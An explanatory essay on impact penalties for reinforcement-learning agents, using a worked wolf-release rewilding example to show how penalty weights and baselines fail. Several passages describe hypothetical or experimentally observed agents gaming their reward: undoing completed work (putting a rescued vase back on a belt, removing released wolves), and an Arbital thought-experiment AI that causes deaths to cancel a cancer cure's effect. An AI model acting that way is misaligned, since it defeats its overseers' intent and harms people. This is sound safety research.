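# Separating intended change from side effects when the goal is a large ecological change

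## What is an impact penalty, and why is rewilding a hard case for it?

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers proposed these penalties to guard against side effects, which are changes the agent makes that aren't part of its task. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. A penalty on change in general gives it a reason, even if the designer didn't anticipate the vase.

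Most work on impact penalties assumes a task that needs little change. Trophic rewilding restores ecosystems by introducing species, often large animals, so that their effects on the food web return and the ecosystem can regulate itself. Giving an agent such a project means asking it to transform a landscape, which conflicts with a rule that penalizes large changes.

### Why a designer cannot list what to leave alone

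Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split an agent's reward into one part for the task and another for how to behave in its environment whatever the task. The task part is fairly easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that task and has presumably thought about it carefully. The other part has to cover everything else that could happen, which Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, call "the much larger space of what not to do". They add that people easily forget their preferences about what not to do, because the world already satisfies them.

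Researchers in logic-based AI faced a closely related problem decades earlier. The frame problem is how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has one rule for painting objects and one for moving them. The program cannot conclude that an object painted blue is still blue after being moved to the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Covering M actions and N properties would take almost M × N additional rules, or close to 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Logicians largely solved the technical problem with the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

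Logicians assume by default that an action leaves most things unchanged. An impact penalty applies much the same default to what people want, treating every change as unwanted unless the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to the logicians' default because some actions change a very great many things. The encyclopedia's example is detonating a bomb. Releasing wolves is less violent, but it also changes a great many things.

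### The general form

Nearly all the proposals fit one formula:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation(actual state, baseline)

The task reward scores the agent on what the designer asked for. The baseline is the state of the world to which the actual state is compared. The deviation measure turns the difference between the two into a number. A simple measure adds up the changes in a list of features, while a more elaborate one counts the states of the world that the agent can no longer reach. The penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

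The formula doesn't mark changes as intended or unintended. It penalizes both, so the agent has reason to make a change only when the reward outweighs the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase that stands in an agent's way and an omelette that an agent has to cook. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can go around the vase, while it has to break eggs to make an omelette.

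An example with invented numbers shows how λ determines which of these effects the agent avoids. Suppose a detour round the vase reduces task reward by 2 points, a broken vase counts as 1 unit of deviation, an omelette earns 50 points, and its broken eggs count as 3 units. With λ = 10, the agent takes the detour, because the penalty for breaking the vase is 10 points, and it makes the omelette, because the penalty for the eggs is only 30. With λ = 1, it breaks the vase, because the penalty is only 1 point. With λ = 20, it doesn't make the omelette, because the penalty for the eggs is 60 points.

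Any λ between 2 and about 16 works here. The range is wide because the wanted change is small relative to its reward. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. If a designer starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps, the agent may go from doing nothing to doing harm in a single step.

Three baselines are in common use:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it stood when the agent began.
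- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything it did up to its latest step, and at that one step had done nothing.

The choice of baseline matters most where the world also changes by itself. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state can improve its score by preventing changes it did not cause, which is called interference. The inaction baseline removes that incentive but can reward offsetting, in which an agent cancels the effects of its own earlier actions. The stepwise version removes the incentive to offset, but it needs a forecast of each action's delayed effects.

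Nobody can observe the worlds that the two inaction baselines describe, so the agent has to predict them. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) therefore list a model of the world as a third component, alongside the baseline and the measure of impact. The agent in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments had a perfect model of what would follow from doing nothing, but no ecologist has such a model for a valley.

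### Rewilding and the trophic cascade

"Trophic" means "to do with feeding". *Trophic rewilding as a restoration approach under emerging novel biosphere conditions* (Svenning, Buitenwerf and Le Roux, 2024) defines trophic rewilding as introducing species to restore the control that animals high in the food web exert on the levels below, and so promote self-regulating, species-rich ecosystems. Its practitioners want an ecosystem that works well and keeps changing, rather than one that matches a fixed list of species from some past date.

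They hope to restart a trophic cascade. In *What is a Trophic Cascade?* (2016), Ripple, Estes and colleagues define it as a set of indirect effects between species that begins with predators and spreads down the food web. For example, wolves eat elk, and elk eat willows and other shrubs. When wolves return, they kill some elk and may frighten others away from dangerous places, so elk browse less and the shrubs recover. Each level changes in the opposite direction to the one above it, and the effect often weakens on the way down, as *Understanding patterns and processes in models of trophic cascades* points out.

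The effects continue beyond the bottom of the chain. Shrubs that recover bear more berries, and grizzly bears eat them. In the sea, otters eat urchins and urchins eat kelp, so the return of otters brings back kelp, which affects fish, crabs and the carbon dioxide in the air. Ripple and colleagues call these further changes "knock-on effects" and don't count them as part of the cascade itself. That is sensible for a definition, but it doesn't help with designing an impact penalty, because a broad deviation measure counts changes in berries as well as changes in elk.

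The chain from predators to herbivores to plants is also less dependable than the diagram suggests. Food supply often affects herbivore numbers as much as predators do, and predators do not control the largest herbivores. Svenning and colleagues see no support for the popular belief, familiar from public discussion of Yellowstone's wolves, that predators broadly hold down herbivore numbers. An agent that released wolves to help willows would be relying on a forecast that ecologists dispute.

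### A valley is not a room with a vase

The usual test task for an impact penalty is very different from rewilding. In the version that Shah and colleagues used, a simulated robot earns reward for reaching a purple door, and a vase stands in its path. A robot that follows only the task reward breaks the vase. A robot goes around the vase if it is also penalized either for changing features from their starting values or for making states harder to reach.

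The penalties pass, but the task is easy. The wanted change in one robot's position and the unwanted change in one object's state can each happen without the other, and both are over in a few steps. Even a small complication can change the result. When the same researchers added a toy train running on a track, the robot penalized for departures from the starting features immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing.

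In a wolf release, the requested change is large, probably larger than most of the damage a designer would want to prevent. A λ high enough to prevent the damage may therefore prevent the release too. The change is also indirect. The agent might only open a crate, and the rest would follow through branching chains of effects among animals and plants. *Elephant Rewilding Indirectly Affects Rodent Site-Use and Behavior* traces one such chain, from elephants to fallen wood to the places that rodents use. Few designers would think to include rodents in a list of things that elephants might disturb.

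The change is also slow, and some of it may not reverse. The clearest recent evidence comes from a Kenyan savanna and concerns plant-eaters, not predators. *Responses of African Savanna Trees to Large Herbivore Extinction and Rewilding* (Coverdale, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that kept every herbivore of 5 kilograms or more out of three half-hectare plots for 18 years and then let them back in. Tree cover in the plots roughly doubled within ten years of the fencing. It fell after the fences came down in 2017, and by 2025 it was 36.5%, compared with 36.2% at the start.

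The number of trees followed a different pattern. It rose from 1,544 per hectare to 3,285 in the first ten years, and at the last count, two years after the herbivores returned, it was only about an eighth below its level before the fences came down. Many young trees had grown too tall for small antelopes to browse. Two years is a short time for a tree, so the difference may yet fade. Still, a penalty based on tree cover could be quite different from one based on the number of trees in the same plots, and a penalty calculated in the early years would miss much of what followed.

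Rewilding also has no obvious date for a final comparison between the valley and a baseline. In the room, the effects stop more or less when the robot does. Rewilding aims at an ecosystem that carries on without its managers, so much of the intended change should happen after the agent's last action. Svenning and colleagues accept that some human intervention is often necessary at first, to overcome the lasting effects of past land use and lost species. *Rewilding plants and vegetation* adds that smaller sites may need it continually or from time to time.

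Impact penalties and rewilding also rest on conflicting premises. Shah and colleagues treat change as suspect because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an agent's interference is more likely to spoil things than to improve them. This is quite plausible for a living room, but people who propose rewilding believe that the present state of the land is the damage. Svenning and colleagues specifically warn against taking a recent, already degraded state as the standard. The same valley may also contain farms, roads and rare orchids that everyone would like to keep, so the premise holds for some parts of it and fails for others. The penalty nevertheless applies a single weight, λ, to all of them.

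### What anyone has tried, and what remains to ask

A limited search found no trial of an impact penalty on a real ecological intervention. Naiff and Goel describe the formal versions of the baselines as illustrations and first steps that are not ready for real-world problems. Krakovna and colleagues offered their experiments as a proof of concept and ran them in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

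The researchers set λ in a way that would not be possible for a wolf release. For each penalty in each gridworld, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Each agent had 10,000 episodes to learn from. A wolf release is a single episode that may last for decades, and there is no hidden measure to score it against.

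The remaining technical question is whether a designer can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and λ so that the penalty exempts the requested change but still applies to the rest. The philosophical question is whether the two can be clearly separated at all. In the wolf example, the recovery of the willows is a goal effect, wanted for its own sake. The fall in elk is a means effect, a change through which the goal is reached. The extra berries for bears are a side effect, though a welcome one. An elk hunter or a bear biologist might well classify these changes differently, and nothing in the formula determines which classification is right.

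## What does the penalty do when most of the change is the goal?

A small model of a valley shows when a λ high enough to make the agent careful is also high enough to stop a wolf release. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The valley example

Four quantities describe the valley, each on a scale where 1 is a full stock. If the agent does nothing, there are no wolves, plenty of elk and few willows, and sheep graze on nearby farms. Releasing wolves changes all four.

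| | Without action | After a wolf release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Elk | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Willow | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Sheep | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The deviation measure adds up the absolute values of these changes, which gives 2.0. The goal effect (willow) and the means effects (wolves and elk) make up 1.9 of that. The remaining 0.1 is a side effect, the sheep that the wolves kill.

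The agent earns a task reward of 3 once the willows have recovered. It can also pay herders to guard the flocks, which costs 0.1 and prevents the whole loss of sheep. The designer charges the penalty once, on the difference between the restored valley and the valley without action. That leaves the agent three options:

- Doing nothing scores 0.
- Releasing wolves without guarding the flocks scores 3 − 2.0λ.
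- Releasing wolves and guarding the flocks scores 2.9 − 1.9λ.

The designer wants the guarded release, but the agent chooses it only at some values of λ.

| λ | Unguarded release | Guarded release | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.95 | releases, doesn't guard |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | releases and guards |
| 1.6 | −0.20 | −0.14 | nothing |

### The useful range of λ

Guarding lowers the reward by 0.1 and avoids 0.1 units of change, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 1. A guarded release beats doing nothing only if 1.9λ is less than 2.9, which means λ is below about 1.53. The penalty therefore favors a guarded release only when λ is between 1 and about 1.53.

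To put the same reasoning in symbols, let u be the task reward, c the reward lost by guarding, D the intended change, and s the side effect that guarding avoids.

- The agent guards if λ > c/s.
- It acts at all if λ < (u − c)/D.
- A λ that satisfies both exists only if D < s(u − c)/c.

In the valley the last expression comes to 2.9. The intended change is 1.9, which is smaller, so some values of λ make the agent both release the wolves and guard the flocks. If guarding lowers the reward by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the expression falls to 1.4 and no value of λ does both. The agent would guard the flocks only if λ were above 2, but it doesn't release the wolves when λ is above 1.5.

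D appears only in the upper limit, so a larger intended change lowers the highest λ at which the agent will act but doesn't change the lowest λ at which it will take care. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, remark that penalizing changes to an agent's goals amounts to reducing the reward for those goals. At λ = 1.2, the penalty on wanted change takes 2.28 of the 3 points and protects nothing. The agent guards the sheep because losing them would add 0.12 to the penalty, while guarding them takes away only 0.10 points. The highest workable λ is about one and a half times the lowest here, compared with eight times in the earlier example of the vase and the omelette.

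Suppose the designer gives a fixed reward for recovery and the agent forecasts a stronger cascade, with elk falling to 0.3 and willow rising to 0.8. D is then 2.3, and the upper limit on λ drops to 1.26. At λ = 1.4, the agent would refuse this better restoration even though it would carry out the weaker one.

Adding features to the measure can also do harm, although a designer would normally add them for safety, since the penalty covers only what the measure counts. For example, if berries, beavers and songbirds each increase by 0.4 after a release, counting them raises the unavoidable change to 3.1, and the useful range disappears.

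The penalty does better against large harms. If an unguarded release would kill all the sheep, s is 1 and the agent guards at any λ above 0.1. A designer could then choose λ = 0.5 with a wide margin either way, although that setting would still allow the loss of a tenth of the flock. An impact penalty works best when the possible disaster is much larger than the intended change, but in a rewilding project the intended change may well be larger.

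In some cases, no λ helps. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste. The system has reason to prefer a reaction with a small amount of toxic waste to one with a larger amount of harmless waste, and changing λ only determines whether the plant runs. Similarly, in the valley, if the agent could poison half the elk instead of releasing wolves, and the poison also killed 0.3 of the sheep, the willows would recover the same amount, but the total change would be only 1.2 because no wolves arrive. The agent would prefer poison to a guarded release at every λ, even though the poison kills three times as many sheep as unguarded wolves would.

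A penalty on lost sheep alone would avoid these problems. It would not apply to the intended change, so no λ, however high, would stop the release. But the designer would have to anticipate the loss of sheep. Even a penalty on a known harm may work partly by making the agent do less overall. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test in which language-model agents could do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing the harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

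### Finding λ by trial

A designer who doesn't know these limits might lower λ step by step until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned that the agent could then go straight from doing nothing to causing harm, and the valley example shows how this could happen.

If the designer starts at λ = 10 and lowers it in steps of 0.7, the agent does nothing at 1.6, and at the next step, 0.9, it releases the wolves and leaves the flocks unguarded. Smaller steps solve the problem if guarding lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. If guarding lowers it by 0.2, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to an unguarded release as λ falls, so smaller steps don't help.

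Armstrong and Levinstein also doubted that a safe range always exists. News of an AI's action might by itself influence economic policy or the future of AI, in ways the AI could predict. The AI would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. That seems far-fetched for a wolf release run by a park service, but the safe range can be empty for other reasons. In the valley, it would be empty if herders were slightly more expensive.

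Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. Dead sheep are easy to count, but if the side effect had been a slow decline in a plant that nobody surveys, the designer would have seen wolves, then willows, and concluded that λ was right.

The best evidence for tuning comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). Its penalty measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other, randomly generated goals. In the paper's gridworlds, it seemed that a designer could lower λ until the agent became effective and stop before it did damage. The upper and lower limits on λ help to explain this. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, but it also ended the episode, and with it the pursuit of every other goal, so it counted as one full unit of change.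 The agent therefore never finished its task when λ was above 1. The lower limit was probably far below 1, because taking care meant little more than a few extra steps, and each step of delay reduced the value of the reward by only 0.4%. We have no reason to expect that precautions in a restoration project would reduce its value by so little.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise λ after observed harms and lower it after safe actions, rather than fixing it in advance. This suits an agent that makes many decisions and soon learns how each turned out, but not one that releases wolves once.

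Another option is to cap total change. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can be understood as the penalty weight that corresponds to such a cap. In the valley, the cap works better than the penalty. A cap of 1.95 units forces the agent to guard the flocks, even where guarding reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 and no value of λ works. But the cap has to lie between 1.9 and 2.0, which requires an accurate forecast of the elk population. If the elk fell by 0.6 instead of 0.5, the 1.95 cap would block the guarded release, and if they fell by only 0.4, it would allow the unguarded one. Few forecasts of elk numbers are likely to be that accurate.

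### When every action changes a great deal

In the model so far, the release changes four things by known amounts. Real ecosystems can be chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow until two histories have little in common. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. The choice of breakfast changed the result, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it should count as a high-impact action, because many other small things could have done the same.

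Opening the wolves' crate an hour later might similarly change which elk die, where the others graze, and eventually which seedlings survive. Let k be the amount of such change that follows from almost anything the agent does. Since k adds to D, the upper limit becomes (u − c)/(D + k). In the valley, a k of 1 is enough to eliminate the useful range.

Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. Where the environment is highly sensitive to ordinary actions, the agent does nothing unless λ is very small, and at such small values the penalty may no longer prevent harm. They add that a better forecaster has a stronger incentive to do nothing, because it foresees more of the consequences and is penalized for more of them. Making the agent worse at forecasting would not solve this, because it also needs its forecasts to avoid real damage.

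Wainwright and Eckersley measured something similar in SafeLife, a grid whose cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Agents had to build or clear patterns and then find an exit, preferably without disturbing fragile green patterns. The penalty was λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, except the agent's own cell and the goal cells.

On still grids, the penalty reduced damage to the green patterns but also lowered performance. Agents that built patterns scored 0.48 of the possible maximum without a penalty, 0.42 with λ = 1, and 0.26 with λ = 1.5. Damage fell from 0.35 of its maximum without a penalty to 0.21 with λ = 1 and 0.13 with λ = 1.5. On grids where some cells kept producing new life at random, performance on the same task fell from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.03 with λ = 1.5.

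The worst result came from a task where the agents only had to reach the exit through a mixture of oscillating and chaotic patterns. A λ of 0.1 cut the share of successful runs from 64.0% to 6.7%, and damage did not fall (0.62 before, 0.65 after). This shows that a small λ can make an agent fail at its task without making it safer, but it isn't a fair test of every impact penalty. The agents had no memory and got stuck in loops even without a penalty, and the starting-state baseline penalized them for changes they hadn't caused.

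One of the two main proposals for dealing with chaos comes from Armstrong and Levinstein, who suggest comparing worlds only on broad features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and using millions or billions of them. In the valley, this would mean counting elk and ignoring where each one stands. Lindner and colleagues object that chaos can affect broad features too, as it does in the weather.

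The other proposal is to compare probabilities. The measure would compare everything that might happen with wolves to everything that might happen without them, rather than comparing one history of each. Droughts and hard winters would appear on both sides and largely cancel out. Wainwright and Eckersley used a version of this to score their agents, though not to train them. They sampled 1,000 states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without.

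Both ideas should reduce k, and may remove most of it if they work well. They don't reduce D, because halving the elk population is a broad and predictable change, which is the kind these measures register. They also don't determine which predictable changes matter. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna how accidentally stirring up the weather differs from deliberately sending a hurricane into a city, other than in how much people care. Krakovna agreed with Rohin Shah's argument that an impact measure can't be both useful and independent of human values.

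### Raising the task reward

If the agent won't release the wolves, the designer could increase its reward for the willows. Raising the reward from 3 to 30 moves the upper limit on λ from 1.53 to about 15.7 and leaves the lower limit at 1. Even with guarding at 0.2, any λ between 2 and 15.7 works. The larger reward therefore solves the problem in the model, but the result depends a good deal on what else the designer changes.

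Turner and colleagues proved that multiplying the whole task reward by some number does not change the agent's best course of action if λ is multiplied by the same number. If the task reward includes the herders' wages, as a project budget would, they rise tenfold along with everything else. The useful range then runs from 10 to about 15.3, which is proportionally as narrow as before.

The designer gains something only by raising the reward for the willows without changing the cost of guarding. By the same proof, an agent with a reward of 30, a guarding cost of 0.1 and λ = 12 behaves like one with a reward of 3, a guarding cost of 0.01 and λ = 1.2. In effect, the designer has set the cost of precautions to a tenth of its real value. A cautious designer might accept that, but the agent would take excessive precautions of every kind, including building fences to stop the bears from getting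 extra berries.

Leaving λ at 1.2 while raising the reward to 30 has a different drawback. The agent still guards the flocks, because guarding takes little effort, but it will now go ahead with any plan that changes less than about 25 units, up from 2.5. The four quantities in the valley can't change by even 4 units in total, so no unavoidable harm could stop the release. Lindner and colleagues have a similar concern that a reward high enough to make an agent leave its finished work in place may also make it ignore side effects.

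Armstrong and Levinstein would cap the task reward at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that it never accepts a huge penalty for a huge gain. This is sensible for an AI that makes paperclips, when a few paperclips are enough. In the valley, the cap has to be high enough to outweigh the penalty on 1.9 units of wanted change, and an agent with that much to gain would also accept the penalty on 1.9 units of damage. Only a different deviation measure could separate the wanted change from the damage, for example one that counts only losses or exempts the goal.

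## Why would an agent undo the restoration it was asked to make?

So far the agent in the valley has received the penalty once, after the willows recovered. Most proposed penalties apply at every step for as long as the world differs from the baseline, while the reward for finishing a task often comes only once. The agent then keeps losing points after it has collected the reward for the restoration, and it can stop the losses by undoing the restoration, which is the harmful form of offsetting.

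### A cured disease and a rescued vase

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an early thought experiment. Someone asks an AI to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible. The AI measures change against a world in which it did nothing, where many people would have died of cancer. The cure lowers the death rate, which counts as a change, so the AI causes enough other deaths to keep the annual statistics constant. In a milder example, an AI asked to paint every car pink might obscure people's vision so that they don't notice. In both cases the AI completes the task and then cancels the consequences that made it worth doing.

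Much simpler agents can also undo what they were rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. An agent with no impact penalty took the vase off and almost always left it off, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on the hidden measure of what the designer wanted. With some penalties based on the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the 50 points, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so these penalties counted an intact vase as a deviation at every remaining step.

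The penalty caused the damage here, because the agent without one saved the vase. For some penalties, tuning λ didn't help, and even the best value scored 0. The agent lost no reward by moving in this gridworld, which probably explains why it acted to avoid even a small penalty.

A few penalties with the same baseline avoided the problem because they counted only states of the world that the agent could no longer reach at all. An agent that has taken a vase off a belt can always put it back, so the rescue incurred no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset. The incentive to undo the intended change arises only when the deviation measure counts that change, as it does in the valley.

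Turner and colleagues got the same result in their own version of the conveyor belt. Two agents with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt, and an agent with no penalty did not. They compare this to a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

### Offsetting in the valley

Suppose the project lasts 20 years and herders guard the flocks throughout, which lowers the agent's total reward by a small amount that we ignore here. The agent earns a single reward of 3 when the willows recover. Each year it also receives a penalty for the 1.9 units by which the valley differs from how it would be without action, which comes to 0.19 a year with λ = 0.1 a year. Removing the wolves subtracts 1. For simplicity, assume that the willows recover within the first year and that the valley reverts at once when the wolves leave, although neither would happen in a real valley.

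The agent has three options:

- Doing nothing scores 0.
- Releasing the wolves and keeping them scores 3 − 20 × 0.19 = −0.8.
- Releasing the wolves and removing them after one year scores 3 − 0.19 − 1 = 1.81.

The agent chooses the third option, and it can plan this from the start. If it could not remove the wolves, it would never release them, because keeping them scores less than doing nothing. The designer would at least notice that no wolves had been released. When the agent can remove them, the designer sees a successful release, rewards the agent for it, and has no wolves a year later.

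| λ per year | Keep the wolves | Remove them after a year | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.24 | 1.96 | releases and keeps |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.91 | releases, then removes |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | 1.81 | releases, then removes |
| 1.20 | −42.60 | −0.28 | nothing |

The agent keeps the wolves only if λ is below about 0.028, but a value that low would not protect the sheep. At λ = 0.028, losing a tenth of the flock every year for 20 years adds less than 0.06 to the penalty. Guarding the flocks reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 even if the reduction is applied only once for the whole period, so the agent would leave them unguarded. With these numbers, no λ makes the agent both keep the wolves and guard the sheep.

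Assuming that the valley reverts at once makes removing the wolves more attractive, but the agent would still come out ahead if the elk and willows never changed back. The absence of wolves alone would save it 0.1 a year, or 1.9 over the remaining 19 years, and it would lose 1 by removing them. The agent might also restock the elk to speed up the reversion.

Naiff and Goel point out that the incentive also applies to impactful things an agent did before it took low impact into account. Suppose an agent released wolves ten years ago and its owners now add a penalty with the original inaction baseline. The agent has reason to start removing the wolves, even if removing them does harm. Naiff and Goel add that reversing old changes can be especially harmful, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, someone in the valley may have borrowed money to build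 a lodge for wolf-watchers.

### Comparing each step with doing nothing

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It takes the agent's earlier actions as given, so releasing the wolves counts as a change only in the year of the release. After that, doing nothing means leaving the wolves where they are, so keeping them adds no penalty, while removing them would be a new change of 1.9 units. With this baseline, keeping the wolves scores 3 − 0.19 = 2.81, and removing them after a year scores 1.62. In the conveyor-belt experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the vase off the belt under every penalty that used this baseline.

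The agent has to forecast delayed effects, because on the day of the release only the number of wolves has changed. By the time the elk, willows and sheep respond, their changes are part of what would happen even if the agent did nothing more. The agent therefore has to compare two predicted futures, one that follows its action and one that follows doing nothing, assuming in both that it takes no further action. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues took a weighted average over all later steps, which seems better suited to slow changes such as tree growth.

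Even a perfect forecast leaves a gap, however. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to go to a store. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise penalty works as follows:

1. When the agent opens the door, it forecasts what will happen if it then does nothing. The forecast includes a broken vase, so the agent pays for the vase at this point.
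2. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what will happen by default.
3. Closing the door would save the vase, but the agent doesn't get its earlier payment back. It has no reason to close the door, so it walks to the store and the vase breaks.

With the original inaction baseline, the agent compares the house to one where nobody opened the door and the vase is intact, so it has a reason to close the door.

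The baseline also determines whether the agent has a reason to protect the sheep. Suppose the agent releases the wolves without guarding the flocks and can hire herders a year later. Under the stepwise baseline, it was penalized for the expected sheep losses when it released the wolves, and those losses are now the default, so hiring herders gains it nothing. If the measure counts every change, as it does in the valley, saving the sheep adds 0.01 to the penalty, because the flock would then be larger than the default. Under the original inaction baseline, hiring herders reduces the penalty by 0.01 a year for 19 years, or 0.19 in total, which is more than the 0.1 they cost. The inaction baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to protect the sheep, but also a reason to get rid of the wolves.

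Guarding the flocks before the release doesn't always help either. A sturdy fence would still be there if the agent stopped acting, so the forecast would include it. But the forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after the release, so herders who need to be paid every year go unpaid and the wolves take the sheep, even if the agent intends to pay them. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and can't plan for its landing, because the forecast ends its actions in mid-air. They would rather have the agent forecast what it will really do next.

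That would count the herders, but it would also allow offsetting again. Naiff and Goel note that an agent that evaluates a whole plan over some period effectively uses the original inaction baseline, restarted at the beginning of that period. It can again improve its score by undoing changes before the period ends. They think this may be an acceptable compromise, since short-term offsetting is often useful and long-term offsetting is more dangerous.

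In the valley, the result depends on the length of the period. With λ = 0.1, the agent keeps the wolves if the period is six years or less, because removing them would then save less than it costs. But the sheep losses add only 0.01 a year, so paying 0.1 for guarding is worthwhile only if the period is longer than ten years. At this λ, no period leads the agent both to keep the wolves and to pay for guarding. A compromise that works for a door may be hard to find for a valley, where harm and benefit both build up slowly.

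The stepwise baseline can also hide new harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The car receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. An agent that manages a restoration for decades could easily be in the same position. If the flock would be lost without the agent's daily attention, the agent has little reason to avoid other damage to the flock.

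### Which effects should an agent undo?

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the conveyor belt are both offsetting, but an agent should do only the first. Krakovna and colleagues say the difference is whether the effect being offset is part of the task's objective. The agent took the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so it shouldn't undo that. It should close the door, because nobody wanted the door open for its own sake. The stepwise baseline can't make this distinction because it removes every incentive to offset, and the original inaction baseline can't because it rewards both kinds of offsetting.

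In the valley, guarding the flocks is desirable offsetting because it cancels a side effect of releasing the wolves, while cutting down the recovered willows would be undesirable offsetting. The wolves are harder to classify. Lindner and colleagues generalize from the door example and say it is desirable to undo any state that is instrumental to a task. The wolves are instrumental because the designer wants them for the sake of the willows. By that rule, the agent should remove them once the willows have grown.

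Removing the wolves once the willows have recovered would usually be a mistake, because the willows still need them. An agent that opens a door on its way to the store can close it after walking through, because the rest of the trip doesn't depend on the door being open. Some means of restoration are also temporary, such as a holding pen or a track cut for the trucks, and a good agent would clear these away. Others have to stay for as long as the restoration is meant to last. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know which effects the goal will depend on in the future, and ecologists often disagree about this. For example, if the willows eventually grew too tall for elk to browse, they might survive without any wolves.

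Some actions, such as shooting a wolf that has learned to kill sheep, cancel part of a side effect but also undo a small part of the restoration.

### Paying for every restored year

If no baseline can be used to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting, the task reward might be. Krakovna and colleagues suggest returning to the original inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. In the conveyor belt example, the agent would receive a reward at each step while the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it, so it would lose future rewards if it put the vase back on the belt and let it break. They argue that a designer should at least be able to say what the task is meant to achieve.

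In the valley, the designer could replace the single reward of 3 with a reward of 0.3 for every year in which the willows are recovered. Each year with wolves then adds 0.3 to the score and subtracts 0.19, so keeping them for 20 years scores 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. Removing them after a year scores −0.89, so the agent keeps them. It also has a reason to guard the flocks, since 20 years of sheep losses would add 0.2 to the penalty and guarding subtracts only 0.1 from the score. Any λ between 0.05 and about 0.155 now gives a lasting and guarded restoration, whereas no value did with the single reward.

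Part of this improvement comes from the increase in total reward from 3 to 6. If the designer spread the original 3 points over 20 years, the agent would earn only 0.15 a year. That is less than the yearly penalty, so the agent would leave the wolves in their crate.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested the idea as one possibility but didn't test it. The paper's experiments concern a different proposal, a deviation measure based on future tasks, and none of the gridworlds tests for offsetting.

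The proposal also protects only what the reward covers. It works for the vase because offsetting would reverse the state that earns the reward. But the AI that cures cancer can leave the cure in place, keep collecting its reward, and still cancel the fall in the death rate. A reward for willows has the same weakness. Suppose the recovered willows bring back beavers, and the measure counts the increase of 0.4. The agent can save 0.04 a year by trapping beavers, and it loses no reward unless the designer included them. As Lindner and colleagues observe, the consequences of a task are often the reason for doing it, and in all but simple tasks a designer can't assign a reward to each one.

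Lindner and colleagues make three further objections. The first is their concern, mentioned earlier, that a reward high enough to protect finished work may make the agent tolerate side effects. In the valley, the agent gains 0.11 from each restored year after paying for the intended change. It will give that up only to avoid a harm that adds at least as much to the penalty. If r is the yearly reward and D is the intended change, the largest one-year side effect it will accept to gain another year is

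r/λ − D = 0.3/0.1 − 1.9 = 1.1 units.

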